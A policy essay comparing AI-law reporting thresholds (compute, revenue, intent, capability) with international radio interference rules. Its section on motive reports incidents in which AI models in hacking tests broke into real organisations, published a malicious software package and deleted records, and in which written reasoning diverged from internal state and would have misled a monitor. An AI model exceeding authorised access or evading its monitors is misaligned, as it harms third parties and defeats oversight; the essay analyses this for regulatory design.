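It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model below the threshold. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's page on Article 52 does not link to such a list, and its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* name no designated model. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports a 2026 designation of ChatGPT, but under that separate law and as a very large online search engine.

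Designation can cover small models that are unusually capable or widely used, which any compute threshold can miss. Its drawback is that an AI provider can't calculate whether the Commission will designate its model. Under the Radio Regulations, a government outside the coordination arc has to point to the 6% calculation to join the talks, and the newcomer can check the result.

### The cost of a false alarm

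Legislators can set a reporting trigger low if a false alarm leads only to some paperwork. Suppose, using invented figures, that a report costs the developer and the regulator $100,000 between them, and that a timely report on a dangerous model would prevent $100 million of harm. Reporting is then worthwhile if more than about one in 1,000 of the models above the line is dangerous. Now suppose that crossing the line blocks the model instead, and that blocking a harmless model wastes $1 billion. Blocking is worthwhile only if more than ten in eleven of the blocked models are dangerous.

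A reporting law and a ban could use the same measurement and still need very different thresholds. A legislature that reused a reporting threshold for a ban would forbid many harmless models, and it would get warnings too late if it reused a ban's threshold for reporting.

A trigger can still be set so low that it becomes wasteful. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had done so by the time of writing. The article argues that smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. Each extra report takes up developers' and regulators' time, and officials reading hundreds of routine notices could miss an important one.

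### The objection that reports bring other burdens

A developer might reply that reporting always brings other burdens. Once a company is on a regulator's list, it may have to publish documents, pay auditors and face penalties for mistakes, so a low threshold would impose all of this on companies whose models are harmless. Whether it would depends on what each law requires when a model crosses the threshold.

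In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must manage risks, report incidents, test their models, including by simulating attacks, and protect both the model and its hardware from theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of open-source models in this category also lose their exemptions from some paperwork. The public list would attach the words "systemic risk" to a company's product, while a satellite network that exceeds the 6% threshold gets no such label.

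Since August the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

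The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models whether or not the models cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Crossing it adds duties that a provider can breach and draws more attention. When the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their extra duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

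The objection is much weaker against the American state laws, which reserve their heavier duties, such as the safety framework and Illinois's yearly audit, for developers with large revenues. California's civil penalties are also aimed at them. Smaller developers must still publish a report with each new model, which is a real burden because it can reveal something to competitors, but a start-up that slightly exceeds the compute threshold doesn't face all of these requirements.

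Under South Korea's law, crossing the compute threshold creates a duty only if the model also meets two other conditions. The provider then has to submit the results of its risk assessment and mitigation, which takes much more work than sending a notice. The revoked American order came closest to a pure reporting duty, but it would still have required developers to hand over their red-teaming results.

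Radio coordination can also be burdensome, since the talks can take years and the newcomer may have to redesign part of its network to get an agreement. But the burden depends on what the engineers find. If better data show no problem, the newcomer can go ahead as planned.

The paper *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends a similar order for AI. Regulators would first use training compute to identify models that warrant notification and further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and then use the results to help choose safeguards. The EU partly follows this order, since providers must reduce the risks their assessments identify, but it requires every provider above the threshold to do an assessment.

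American legislators have separated light duties from heavy ones by revenue, which shows whether a company can afford an audit but is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A 2024 bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have used two compute thresholds instead, requiring registration and benchmark tests at the lower and a safety plan and a permit at the higher. The EU could make a smaller change by keeping 10^25 FLOP as the point at which providers submit their compute estimate and basic test results, and requiring full evaluations only if a model crossed a higher threshold or those results gave reason to.

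## Deciding whether intent belongs in the test

People who argue about whether a law should consider "intent" may mean different things by it. Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sell it to hospitals. The number of operations is a planned quantity, and use in hospitals is the model's purpose. Intent in the strict sense is a wish to cause some result, such as hurting people. An official can check the quantity against a contract for computing time and the purpose against the company's sales material, but has no comparable document for a wish to do harm.

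Radio law does not consider motive in its basic rule or in the calculations that trigger coordination, and a reporting trigger for AI can ignore motive too. The case for ignoring purpose is weaker than the case for ignoring motive. Planned quantities are useful because they let a duty to report begin before training ends.

### "Whatever their purpose"

The early radio conventions required governments to organise stations so that, as far as possible, they did not disturb one another. Delegates from 80 countries revised this rule in Washington in 1927. Tenhula and Frank record that the new convention applied it to all stations, "whatever their object may be", though still only "so far as possible". The Madrid convention of 1932 repeated both phrases.

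The rule is now in Article 45 of the ITU Constitution, the treaty that sets out the organisation's structure and its members' basic duties. All stations, "whatever their purpose", must operate without causing harmful interference, according to the current wording quoted by the space lawyer Ram Jakhu in *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements*. That wording no longer includes "so far as possible", so the duty is stricter than it was in 1927.

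Under this rule an operator can't excuse harmful interference by pointing to a worthy cause. If a charity's transmitter drowns out a neighbouring country's broadcasts, the charity has to fix the problem, just as a commercial station would.

Purpose still matters elsewhere in the Radio Regulations. The treaty's allocation table divides the spectrum among some 40 services, or kinds of use, such as broadcasting, so a government has to know what a station is for before it can choose a frequency. Once the station is on the air, its purpose gives it no right to cause harmful interference to stations that follow the rules.

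### Where radio law asks about aims

No. 15.1 of the Radio Regulations forbids unnecessary transmissions, superfluous signals, false or misleading signals, and signals without identification. No. 15.2 limits a station's power to what it needs for a satisfactory service. Officials applying these rules can't call a transmission unnecessary without knowing what the station is for. They don't always need to know the motive, because a faulty beacon that broadcasts the wrong position sends a misleading signal even if its owner never meant to deceive.

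Since 2024 the Radio Regulations Board has used No. 15.1 against jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation systems such as GPS. A jammer drowns out the satellites' signals, while a spoofer imitates them so receivers calculate a false position. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, which collects the Board's decisions, shows how little the Board's response depended on motive. In early 2025, after measurements traced interference in the Baltic region to Russian territory, the Board urged Russia to comply with Article 45, No. 15.1 and several other provisions. In mid-2025 it went further and noted that Russia had caused the interference deliberately, "as a means to protect its infrastructure".

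The Board then cited the same provisions in stronger language. It added that a war between two countries could not justify endangering others. In March 2026 it noted that Latvia had received no response to its interference reports. As Jakhu points out, the ITU has no power to impose sanctions, so proof of intent would have added little to what the Board could do.

As the Board described it, Russia transmitted deliberately to protect something else, and the danger to Baltic aircraft was a side effect. A rule against stations intended to endanger aircraft might have missed the case.

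Jordan and Egypt made similar complaints about Israel, which at first reported that it had found no source in its territory matching their descriptions. The three governments met in July 2025. Israel then committed to transmit only in response to an "imminent and verifiable threat" to lives or vital infrastructure, and never for more than 15 minutes. It later reported that no complaints had followed, and the Board considered the cases resolved. Israel's neighbours can time a transmission with a receiver, but would find it much harder to establish whether it was a response to a real threat.

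A country accused of deliberate interference can also accuse others of it. According to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), Russia complained that somebody in Ukraine had been deliberately jamming channels on its Yamal 402 satellite. The Board urged Ukraine to comply with No. 15.1 and Article 45 and asked the Bureau, if the interference continued, to invite Ukraine to investigate. The summary records no finding on whether the interference was deliberate.

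The treaties make one large exception based on use. Article 48 of the Constitution, titled "Installations for National Defence Services" in ITU's *Collection of the basic texts adopted by the Plenipotentiary Conference 2023* (2023), leaves countries their "entire freedom" over military radio installations. For these installations, it requires measures against harmful interference only "so far as possible", a qualification that governments dropped from the general rule.

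Under American radio law, punishment for interference depends on a person's state of mind. The Radio Act of 1912 required private operators to have a licence if their equipment would cause interference across state or national borders, whatever their motives. But it also made interfering "willfully or maliciously" a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to a year in prison, or both. The current offence, in section 333 of title 47 of the United States Code, still uses "willfully or maliciously", so deliberate interference can be an offence even without malice.

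Congress thus used likely effects to decide who needed a licence and state of mind to decide who had committed a crime. An AI law could do the same, with a reporting trigger that ignores intent and separate offences for people who deliberately cause harm or lie to the regulator.

### Plans and purposes in AI law

Compute thresholds apply regardless of motive. A company building a medical assistant would reach a threshold of 10^26 operations at the same point as a company building a tool for fraud.

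California's phrase "has used, or intends to use" covers planned computing as well as computing already done. A developer that has completed 3 × 10^25 operations of a planned 2 × 10^26 is 15% of the way through its run but is already a frontier developer. Without the reference to plans, the law would not apply until the run reached 10^26 operations, its halfway point. Officials could look for evidence of the plan in the developer's budget, its reserved chips and the settings of the training run, and later check the plan against the final count.

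A developer could still be vague, for example by saying that it will decide at 9 × 10^25 operations whether to continue, while holding a reservation for twice that amount. An official would then have to judge which figure was the real plan, but could at least examine the reservation contract.

The California Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year. The legislature told it to consider that developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, that the test should be simple, and that outsiders should be able to verify the result. A compute threshold meets these criteria fairly well, but a test of motive would do badly, especially on verification.

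The European Union relies much more on purpose when it regulates finished AI systems. The AI Act classifies many systems as high-risk because of their intended use, such as sorting job applications or assessing a person's creditworthiness. It defines "intended purpose" by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Officials can therefore classify a recruitment tool by reading these documents, without investigating the company's motives.

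This approach suits a product with a stated use but not a general-purpose model, because customers may use the same model to screen job applicants, write software or plan meals, and the developer can't list every use in advance. The Act's separate threshold of 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models avoids that problem.

The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. California's exception is narrower. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

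Exemptions like these are harder to administer than a compute threshold because a model's use can change after training. A university might train a model for research and license it to a company a year later. The model would have the same weights and therefore the same abilities, but the exemption would no longer apply. A legislature could exempt research models from audits and published safety frameworks while still requiring a short notice, so that the regulator would already know about the model when its use changed. Defence ministries would probably object to sending even that to a civilian regulator, so the legislature might have to name a body with security clearance to receive it.

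### Why motive makes a poor trigger

An investigation by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how hard it can be to establish the reasons for an action. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In September the company added a fourth incident and revised its account of the others in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

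The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but somebody had configured the test environment wrongly and the real internet was within reach. The models came to different conclusions about where they were:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
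- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable from the test network and shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was in a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake.

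Anthropic has not yet examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, as closely as the other three. In the three cases above, the models' stated beliefs differed, but each model entered real systems without permission. A reporting rule based on unauthorised entry would treat these cases alike, while one based on malicious intent would require somebody to decide what each model had believed, and perhaps whether a model can have intentions at all.

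In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". To test that explanation, its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original record with the evidence edited. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Measurements of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that some of its statements did not match its internal state.

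Anthropic could read every step these models had taken, rerun the models and examine their internals, and it still reached only tentative conclusions about what they believed. A regulator that wanted to know a company's motives would have none of these tools. Courts infer people's intentions from emails, conduct and testimony, but they usually do so after an event and may take months, whereas a reporting duty has to work before anything has gone wrong.

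Asking developers about motive also invites self-serving answers. If 50 developers had to say whether they meant to cause harm, all 50 would say no, even if one of them did mean to. Anthropic found a related problem with its new software for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Mythos 5's written claims to be in a simulation would have misled the software, so it would have missed the incident. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

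Serious accidents also happen without ill will. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and testers had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and there too the model took unauthorised actions.

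Jakhu describes a 315-million-euro European satellite, built to measure soil moisture and ocean salinity, that suffered interference in a band reserved for such measurements. The sources included over-powerful television and radio links and security systems. Their operators were breaking the rules, but they had no obvious reason to interfere with the satellite.

A radio station's operator usually controls the transmitter that causes the interference, but a customer or a thief may misuse an AI model long after its developer has finished training it. Knowing the developer's motives would reveal little about the motives of whoever misused the model.

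A trigger based on motive would also make every report a confession, and developers are less likely to send a confession than a notice that gives only the amount of compute they used.

State of mind is still worth investigating after an incident is reported, but it doesn't help to decide who must report one. Anthropic classified the models' behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, which suggested changes to its training and testing as well as to the faulty network. A regulator deciding on a penalty would want to know whether a company had been careless or had lied.

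### Equal compute and unequal risk

The best argument for including intent in the trigger is that the same amount of compute can produce models with very different risks. Suppose one laboratory uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather, and another uses the same amount to train a model that writes software and can operate computers by itself. The second model warrants early scrutiny much more than the first. A rule based only on compute would require the same report from both laboratories, and asking what each model is for seems an obvious remedy.

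Legislators can exclude the weather model without asking about anyone's aims. California covers only models that are trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. The word "designed" refers to a plan, but an official can check whether the model is general by giving it varied tasks. Some models do behave differently under test. The European definition is based more directly on what the model can do, since it requires significant generality and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

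A test based on generality alone would exclude some narrow models that could be dangerous, such as one trained to design proteins or viruses. Executive Order 14110 addressed this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data (DNA, RNA and protein sequences), alongside its general threshold of 10^26. An official could apply that rule by examining the training data. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme would both have to report, and the regulator could ask more questions afterwards.

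But the word "primarily" leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations on a mixture that is 40% biological sequences and 60% ordinary text. If each unit of data takes about the same amount of computation, the developer has spent 4 × 10^23 operations on biology, four times the lower threshold. The lower threshold still doesn't apply, because most of the mixture is text. A legislature could close the gap by dropping "primarily" and counting only the operations spent on biological sequences.

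Subject matter works less well for hacking than for biology. Biological sequences have a recognisable format, but a model learns to attack computers partly from the same code and exercises that teach it to write and repair software. A law that named "cyberattack data" would lead to arguments about whether ordinary programming material counted, and developers might describe their data so as to stay below the threshold. For hacking, a model's tested ability may be a better basis for extra duties than its training data.

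Some differences in risk would remain even then. Two companies could train similar general-purpose models on similar data, but only one might plan to remove the safeguards and sell the model to criminals. No measurement of training would distinguish them. Both would have to report, so the neutral trigger would cover the dangerous company without identifying it as dangerous. Police or regulators with evidence of its plans could still act under other laws.

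The EU's ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images mentions intent but doesn't depend on it. The ban also covers foreseeable results, so a provider can't avoid it just by denying that it meant the system to be used that way.

### A test for drafters

Someone drafting a reporting trigger can check whether an official could apply each phrase without knowing anything about the developer's aims. The table shows the results of this test for wording from the AI and radio laws.

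| Wording | What an official would examine | Are the developer's aims needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training records | No |
| "Intends to use" at least that much compute | Budget, reserved chips, settings of the training run | Only the planned quantity |
| "Designed for generality of output" | The range of tasks the model can perform | No, if the official tests the model |
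| Trained primarily on biological sequence data | The contents of the training data | No |
| Intended for recruitment | Instructions, sales material, technical documentation | The stated use, but not the motive |
| Developed solely for scientific research | Research plans and all later uses | Yes, the planned use |
| "Willfully or maliciously" interferes | Conduct, messages, testimony | Yes, the state of mind |

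A phrase that fails the test can still be useful. The last row describes an offence, for which a court should consider state of mind. The row on research describes an exemption, and a legislature may accept the extra work of policing it to spare universities the heavier duties.

An "intends to use" test could be easier to apply if the law tied it to a document. For example, a duty to report could begin when a developer starts a training run whose approved plan exceeds 10^26 operations, or when the actual count passes that figure, whichever comes first. An official would need only the plan and the count. If the developer abandoned the run early, it could withdraw its notice without explaining why it had wanted the model.

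## Choosing the quantity to measure

A legal threshold can apply to a source, such as a transmitter's power or the compute used in a training run, or to an effect, such as interference at a receiver or injury to people. An operator usually knows the source quantity in advance, but the law is meant to control the effect. American regulators once tried to base radio rules on the effect instead of the source, and their difficulties help explain why AI laws set thresholds in computing operations.

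### From transmitter to receiver

In open space, a short formula gives the power that reaches a receiver:

Pr = Pt × Gt × Gr × (λ / 4πd)²

Pt is the transmitter's power, Gt and Gr are the gains of the two antennas towards each other, λ is the wavelength and d is the distance between them. At 6.6 GHz, a one-watt transmitter delivers about 1.3 billionths of a watt to a simple antenna 100 metres away, and a quarter of that at 200 metres. A dish designed for this band picks up at most 1/1,600 as much power from a transmitter 20 degrees to the side as from one straight ahead.

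A licence can state the transmitted power, Pt, in one line. To calculate the interference at a receiver, a regulator also needs to know its distance from the transmitter and the characteristics of both antennas. How much harm the interference does then depends on the receiver's filters.

### The interference temperature proposal

The FCC traditionally controlled interference by regulating transmitters' power, location and frequency. In 2002 an FCC task force recommended measuring interference at the receiver instead. The commission sought public comment on the idea in its notice *Establishment of an Interference Temperature Metric to Quantify and Manage Interference* (2003).

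Interference temperature is the power of all unwanted signals and noise at a receiving antenna, divided by the bandwidth and by Boltzmann's constant. If an antenna picks up 4 × 10^-15 watts of noise and unwanted signals in a band one megahertz wide, the interference temperature is 290 K. If the limit were 400 K, new transmitters could together add 110 K, or about 1.5 × 10^-15 watts. With simple antennas at 6.6 GHz, a single device could transmit about 1.2 millionths of a watt from 100 metres away, or four times as much from 200 metres.

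The FCC hoped that licensed users would know the most interference they could ever face, and that makers of unlicensed devices, such as Wi-Fi equipment, could use licensed bands wherever the interference temperature was below the limit.

The notice described several ways to measure the temperature continuously, as the limit would require. A device could take its own reading, add the interference its signal would cause and calculate whether it could transmit. Licensed receivers could send readings to a central site, which would broadcast the results. A grid of monitoring stations could do the same for a whole region. If the temperature was in danger of exceeding the limit, a device would change frequency, lower its power, redirect its antenna or stop transmitting. If devices couldn't respond automatically, the FCC might have to restrict sales of new ones.

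The FCC proposed a simpler trial in two bands, around 6.6 and 13 GHz, used by satellite uplinks and fixed microwave links. To protect the satellites, all the devices on the ground together could raise a satellite receiver's noise temperature by no more than 5%, slightly stricter than the ITU's 6% trigger for coordination. In a sample calculation, the FCC estimated that about 53 million devices could share the lower band and 370 million the upper one, at powers of perhaps one to four watts. The existing limit for unlicensed devices there was about 75 billionths of a watt per megahertz. To protect the microwave links, each device would check for licensed signals before transmitting and avoid any channel on which it detected a strong one.

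### The objections and the end of the proposal

A monitor's reading may differ greatly from the interference at the receiver the monitor is supposed to protect. The NTIA, which manages the federal government's own use of spectrum, supported studying the use of such readings but explained several causes of error (NTIA 2004). A monitor at street level and a receiver on a tower get different signals. A monitor that receives from all directions averages out a strong signal that a dish might be pointing at. If the monitor's antenna is horizontal and the signal is vertically polarised, the reading can be more than 100 times too low. Measuring in narrower bands and more directions would give more detail, but it would take longer and could miss short peaks.

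Some companies that stood to gain from the proposal agreed. According to TV Technology's *MSTV files Reply Comments in Interference Temperature Proceeding*, broadcasters opposing the FCC quoted Proxim, a maker of unlicensed devices, as concluding that a device had no good way to tell from its own surroundings whether it would interfere with another. The Wi-Fi Alliance had also said that a reading at one point could be a poor guide to the noise nearby. These statements are stronger evidence than the broadcasters' complaints because Proxim and the Wi-Fi Alliance wanted access to more spectrum.

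The same interference temperature can also harm some radio users more than others. Radio astronomers average their measurements over long periods, often about 2,000 seconds, which can shrink random noise about 200,000-fold but hardly reduces interference. The National Academy of Sciences' committee on radio frequencies calculated that observations near 1.4 GHz could tolerate only eight millionths of a kelvin of interference. It called monitoring such levels impractical and asked the FCC to keep estimating interference from transmitters' characteristics and how much the signal weakens along its path.

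The proposal didn't settle how much interference was too much, either. NTIA described interference temperature as "merely a measuring tool" and said regulators would still need a separate standard of permissible interference for each service. They would also have to decide whether to protect average receivers or the most sensitive ones. NTIA favoured the most sensitive and wanted a limit of 1% rather than 5% for the satellites. Two phone companies, Cingular and BellSouth, mocked the promise of greater certainty. Kirby (2004) reported in *Licensees Blast FCC's Proposal On Interference 'Temperature'* that they thought the only certain result was more interference.

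The FCC ended the proceeding in May 2007. In its closing order, which had the same title as the notice, it said that commenters generally considered the approach unworkable, that supporters had offered no specific technical rules, and that the record was out of date. CommLawBlog's *FCC Abandons Interference Temperature Idea* (2007) said the plan had "a great many variables and unknowns".

The commission closed the case "without prejudice to its substantive merits" and did not rule that regulation by effect was impossible. Commissioner Michael Copps wrote that the idea still held promise. Public Knowledge, a communications policy advocacy group, attributed the decision partly to the chairman's wish to clear out old cases. On the same day, the FCC also dropped its inquiry into receivers' immunity to interference (ARRL, *FCC Terminates Proceeding on Receiver Interference Immunity Performance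 Specifications*, 2007). NTIA had wanted to use that inquiry to define the model receiver on which the temperature limits would depend.

The satellite part of the plan had a better foundation. NTIA pointed out that satellite engineers had long used rises in noise temperature, because their receivers are very far from the sources of interference. The ITU's 6% trigger is also based on effect, but governments calculate that effect from the planned stations' characteristics and the path between them, so they don't need to measure it live. Interference temperature would have applied a similar idea to millions of mobile devices whose distance from the nearest licensed receiver was unknown.

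### Why AI law needs a proxy

No formula links training compute to harm the way one links received power (Pr) to transmitted power (Pt). *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can predict only roughly what even the first step, from compute to ability, will produce in a training run. The paper also associates the assumption that ability comes mainly from scale with the "pretraining paradigm" of the preceding several years.

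Few predictions, even rough ones, link a model's abilities to the harm it will cause. Suppose one company offers a model only through a monitored service, while another publishes a model trained with the same compute for anyone to download and alter. The second company can't cut off a criminal who has a copy. The risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how well their targets defend themselves. A radio engineer who doesn't know the distance to a receiver can measure it and put it into an equation, but an AI regulator has no agreed equation for predicting harm from facts like these.

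This limits what drafters can borrow from the radio treaty. A radio engineer can calculate how much power a new transmitter may use from the interference existing users can tolerate, but a legislature can't calculate a threshold number of operations from a harm such as 50 deaths. It has to choose a proxy and accept that the proxy will sometimes be wrong.

### Comparing the candidates

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds for AI by whether they measure the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself or its impact. Laws in other fields use all of these. The US Clean Air Act requires permits for certain plants that could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, so a permit can depend on emissions that haven't happened yet. Another US law limits lead in accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can test. The EU's Digital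 Services Act applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

For each candidate quantity, a drafter can ask when the developer knows the figure, whether outsiders can check it, whether it tracks risk, what it costs to measure, and how easily somebody can distort it.

| Quantity | Known before training ends? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track risk? | Cost to measure | Ease of distortion |
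|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Partly, through whoever runs the computers | Loosely | Low | Fairly hard, apart from disputes over counting |
| Training cost | Yes, from the budget | Partly, from invoices | Loosely, and it shifts with chip prices | Low | Moderate: discounts and in-house chips change the figure |
| Tested capability | Only in part | Yes, with access to the model | Most directly | High | Easy if the developer runs weak tests |
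| Number of users | No | Poorly for downloadable models | Shows reach, not severity | Low for a hosted service | Moderate: depends on who counts as a user |
| Developer's revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes, if someone audits the accounts | Weakly | Very low | Moderate, unless the law counts affiliates |
| Developer's spending on AI research | Yes, from the budget | Partly, if accounts separate it | Covers the whole company, but misses cheap models | Moderate | Moderate: firms can relabel or move costs |

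User numbers can't trigger an early report because they are available only after release. A developer can also hardly follow special rules on training data if it learns only then that they applied. User numbers would also miss models that a company keeps for itself. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets.

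Tested capability is closer to the effect than the other candidates are. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal AI centre develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also define frontier AI by performance, but they acknowledge that proxies such as compute and revenue are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

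Ball and Ramakrishnan have a stronger objection to using capability as a trigger, which is that a company has a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if finding one brings it under the law. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which properties should cause alarm. It therefore works better to use some other trigger and require capability tests of the companies it covers.

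### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim recommends this order, with compute as the trigger, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, which he developed further with Leonie Koessler. A developer that crosses the compute threshold can't avoid the law by declining to test its model.

Heim's case for compute is that it is adequate in several respects, though it may not be the best measure in any one of them. A developer knows the figure before training, so it has time to improve security against theft, and cloud companies can confirm heavy usage without seeing the model or its data. Heim also argues that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it will, with the same methods, generally get a weaker and less dangerous model. By contrast, a company can lower a benchmark score without making its model less capable.

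A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to confirm its figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and hardly any reported that it did.

Compute also separates large developers from small ones, since training with ten times as much compute costs roughly ten times as much. Heim assumed in 2024 that a leading chip cost $1.80 an hour. If such a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $125 million. That is close to the $100 million cost threshold that California's vetoed bill SB 1047 added as a second condition. But if the hourly price fell by half, the same run would cost about $62 million and fall below that threshold, although the model would be just as capable.

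The main criticism of using compute as the measure is that developers have found other ways to improve models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning after the initial training and to the computing it did while answering. The same model performs better on many tasks when it has longer to work. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them took much compute to train. Brundage and colleagues call it "perilous" to anchor a rule to one use of computing power.

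A filter for short reports can tolerate some of this error, because a false alarm does little harm. Missed models are a bigger problem, since nobody would ask their developers for test results. Heim concedes that more efficient methods reduce the compute a given ability requires.

### Measuring the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies rather than models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say legislators could count only spending on computing.

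Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that many dangers arise from how a company works. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A company might own one model that acts skilfully by itself and a weaker one that knows how to make biological weapons, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart. Rules about a single model can miss all of these dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug already on the market doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

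A company-based law also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a duty to report each new model would lead to arguments about which changes count. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on everything it is building, and report between those times on any major decision likely to add substantial new abilities or risks.

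The obvious way to evade such a law is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot because so few firms work at the frontier. But their sample wording would never cover a company that spent $900 million in each of two years, although it had spent $1.8 billion in all.

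The wording also covers only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models that roughly match or exceed human reasoning. Because the aim need only be foreseeable, officials would not have to prove what a company wanted, but they would still have to decide which projects had such an aim. Counting all spending on computing for AI training would be simpler.

A bigger problem is a capable model from a company that spends little. Three weeks before the entity-based proposal appeared, Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against ordinary measures of company size because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI were also fairly small by headcount. Measuring AI spending instead would capture those two, but not a developer that needs little money. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit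 they have no very good answer for regulating developers behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread to many of them, but maintain that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

### Why laws pair compute with revenue

The American state laws combine the two approaches, using compute to decide which developers are covered and revenue to decide which of them have the heavier duties. Some of those duties, such as reporting on the risks of internal use, concern the whole organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan think mixed triggers of this kind could be a sensible intermediate step.

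The revenue and compute tests each correct a fault in the other. Revenue alone would cover a supermarket chain that was only experimenting with AI, while compute alone would put the same burdens on a start-up as on a large company. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* observes that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But that exemption weakens as computing gets cheaper, whereas a revenue test continues to protect small companies.

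Pairing the compute threshold with a revenue threshold exempts companies with plenty of money but few sales from the heavier duties. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion, spends $1.2 billion on research in a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. If its revenue is $100 million, it has only the lighter duties and doesn't need a published safety framework, although it could afford one. Because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, a fast-growing company can also pass $500 million in February and avoid the heavier duties until the following January. A company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under these laws, however high its revenue.

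Legislators could close the first gap by applying the heavier duties to developers with either high revenue or high spending on AI computing. The start-up would then be covered in the year it made its plans, while a university group with a small budget would stay exempt. A duty to send a short notice before a large training run needs no financial test, because any developer that can pay for 10^26 operations can also afford to send the notice.

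## Setting the number

Radio engineers usually start from how much interference a receiver can tolerate and work back to a limit for each transmitter. The lawmakers who chose the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds started from the AI models that existed in 2023. Critics can still dispute a limit set by the radio method, but they can see which assumption they disagree with.

### Dividing an allowance

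ITU (2006), a recommendation on satellite links below 30 GHz, allows interference from all sources to total up to 32% of a link's own noise. Other satellite systems get 25 percentage points of that, other services with equal rights in the band get 6, and everything else gets 1. If the satellite network uses the same frequencies more than once, it already interferes with itself a little, so other satellite systems get only 20 points and the total falls to 27%.

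The next step is to decide how much of the satellite share one neighbour may use. ITU (2002) recommends limiting interference from any one other geostationary network to 6% of the noise, the same figure as in the coordination trigger. A 25% share therefore has room for four neighbours at their full allowance, with 1% left over.

Engineers chose a total noise increase of 27%, or about 1 dB, as a reasonable amount to accept to allow spectrum sharing. They could have chosen 20% or 40%, because physics does not determine the figure.

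### The limits on satellite constellations

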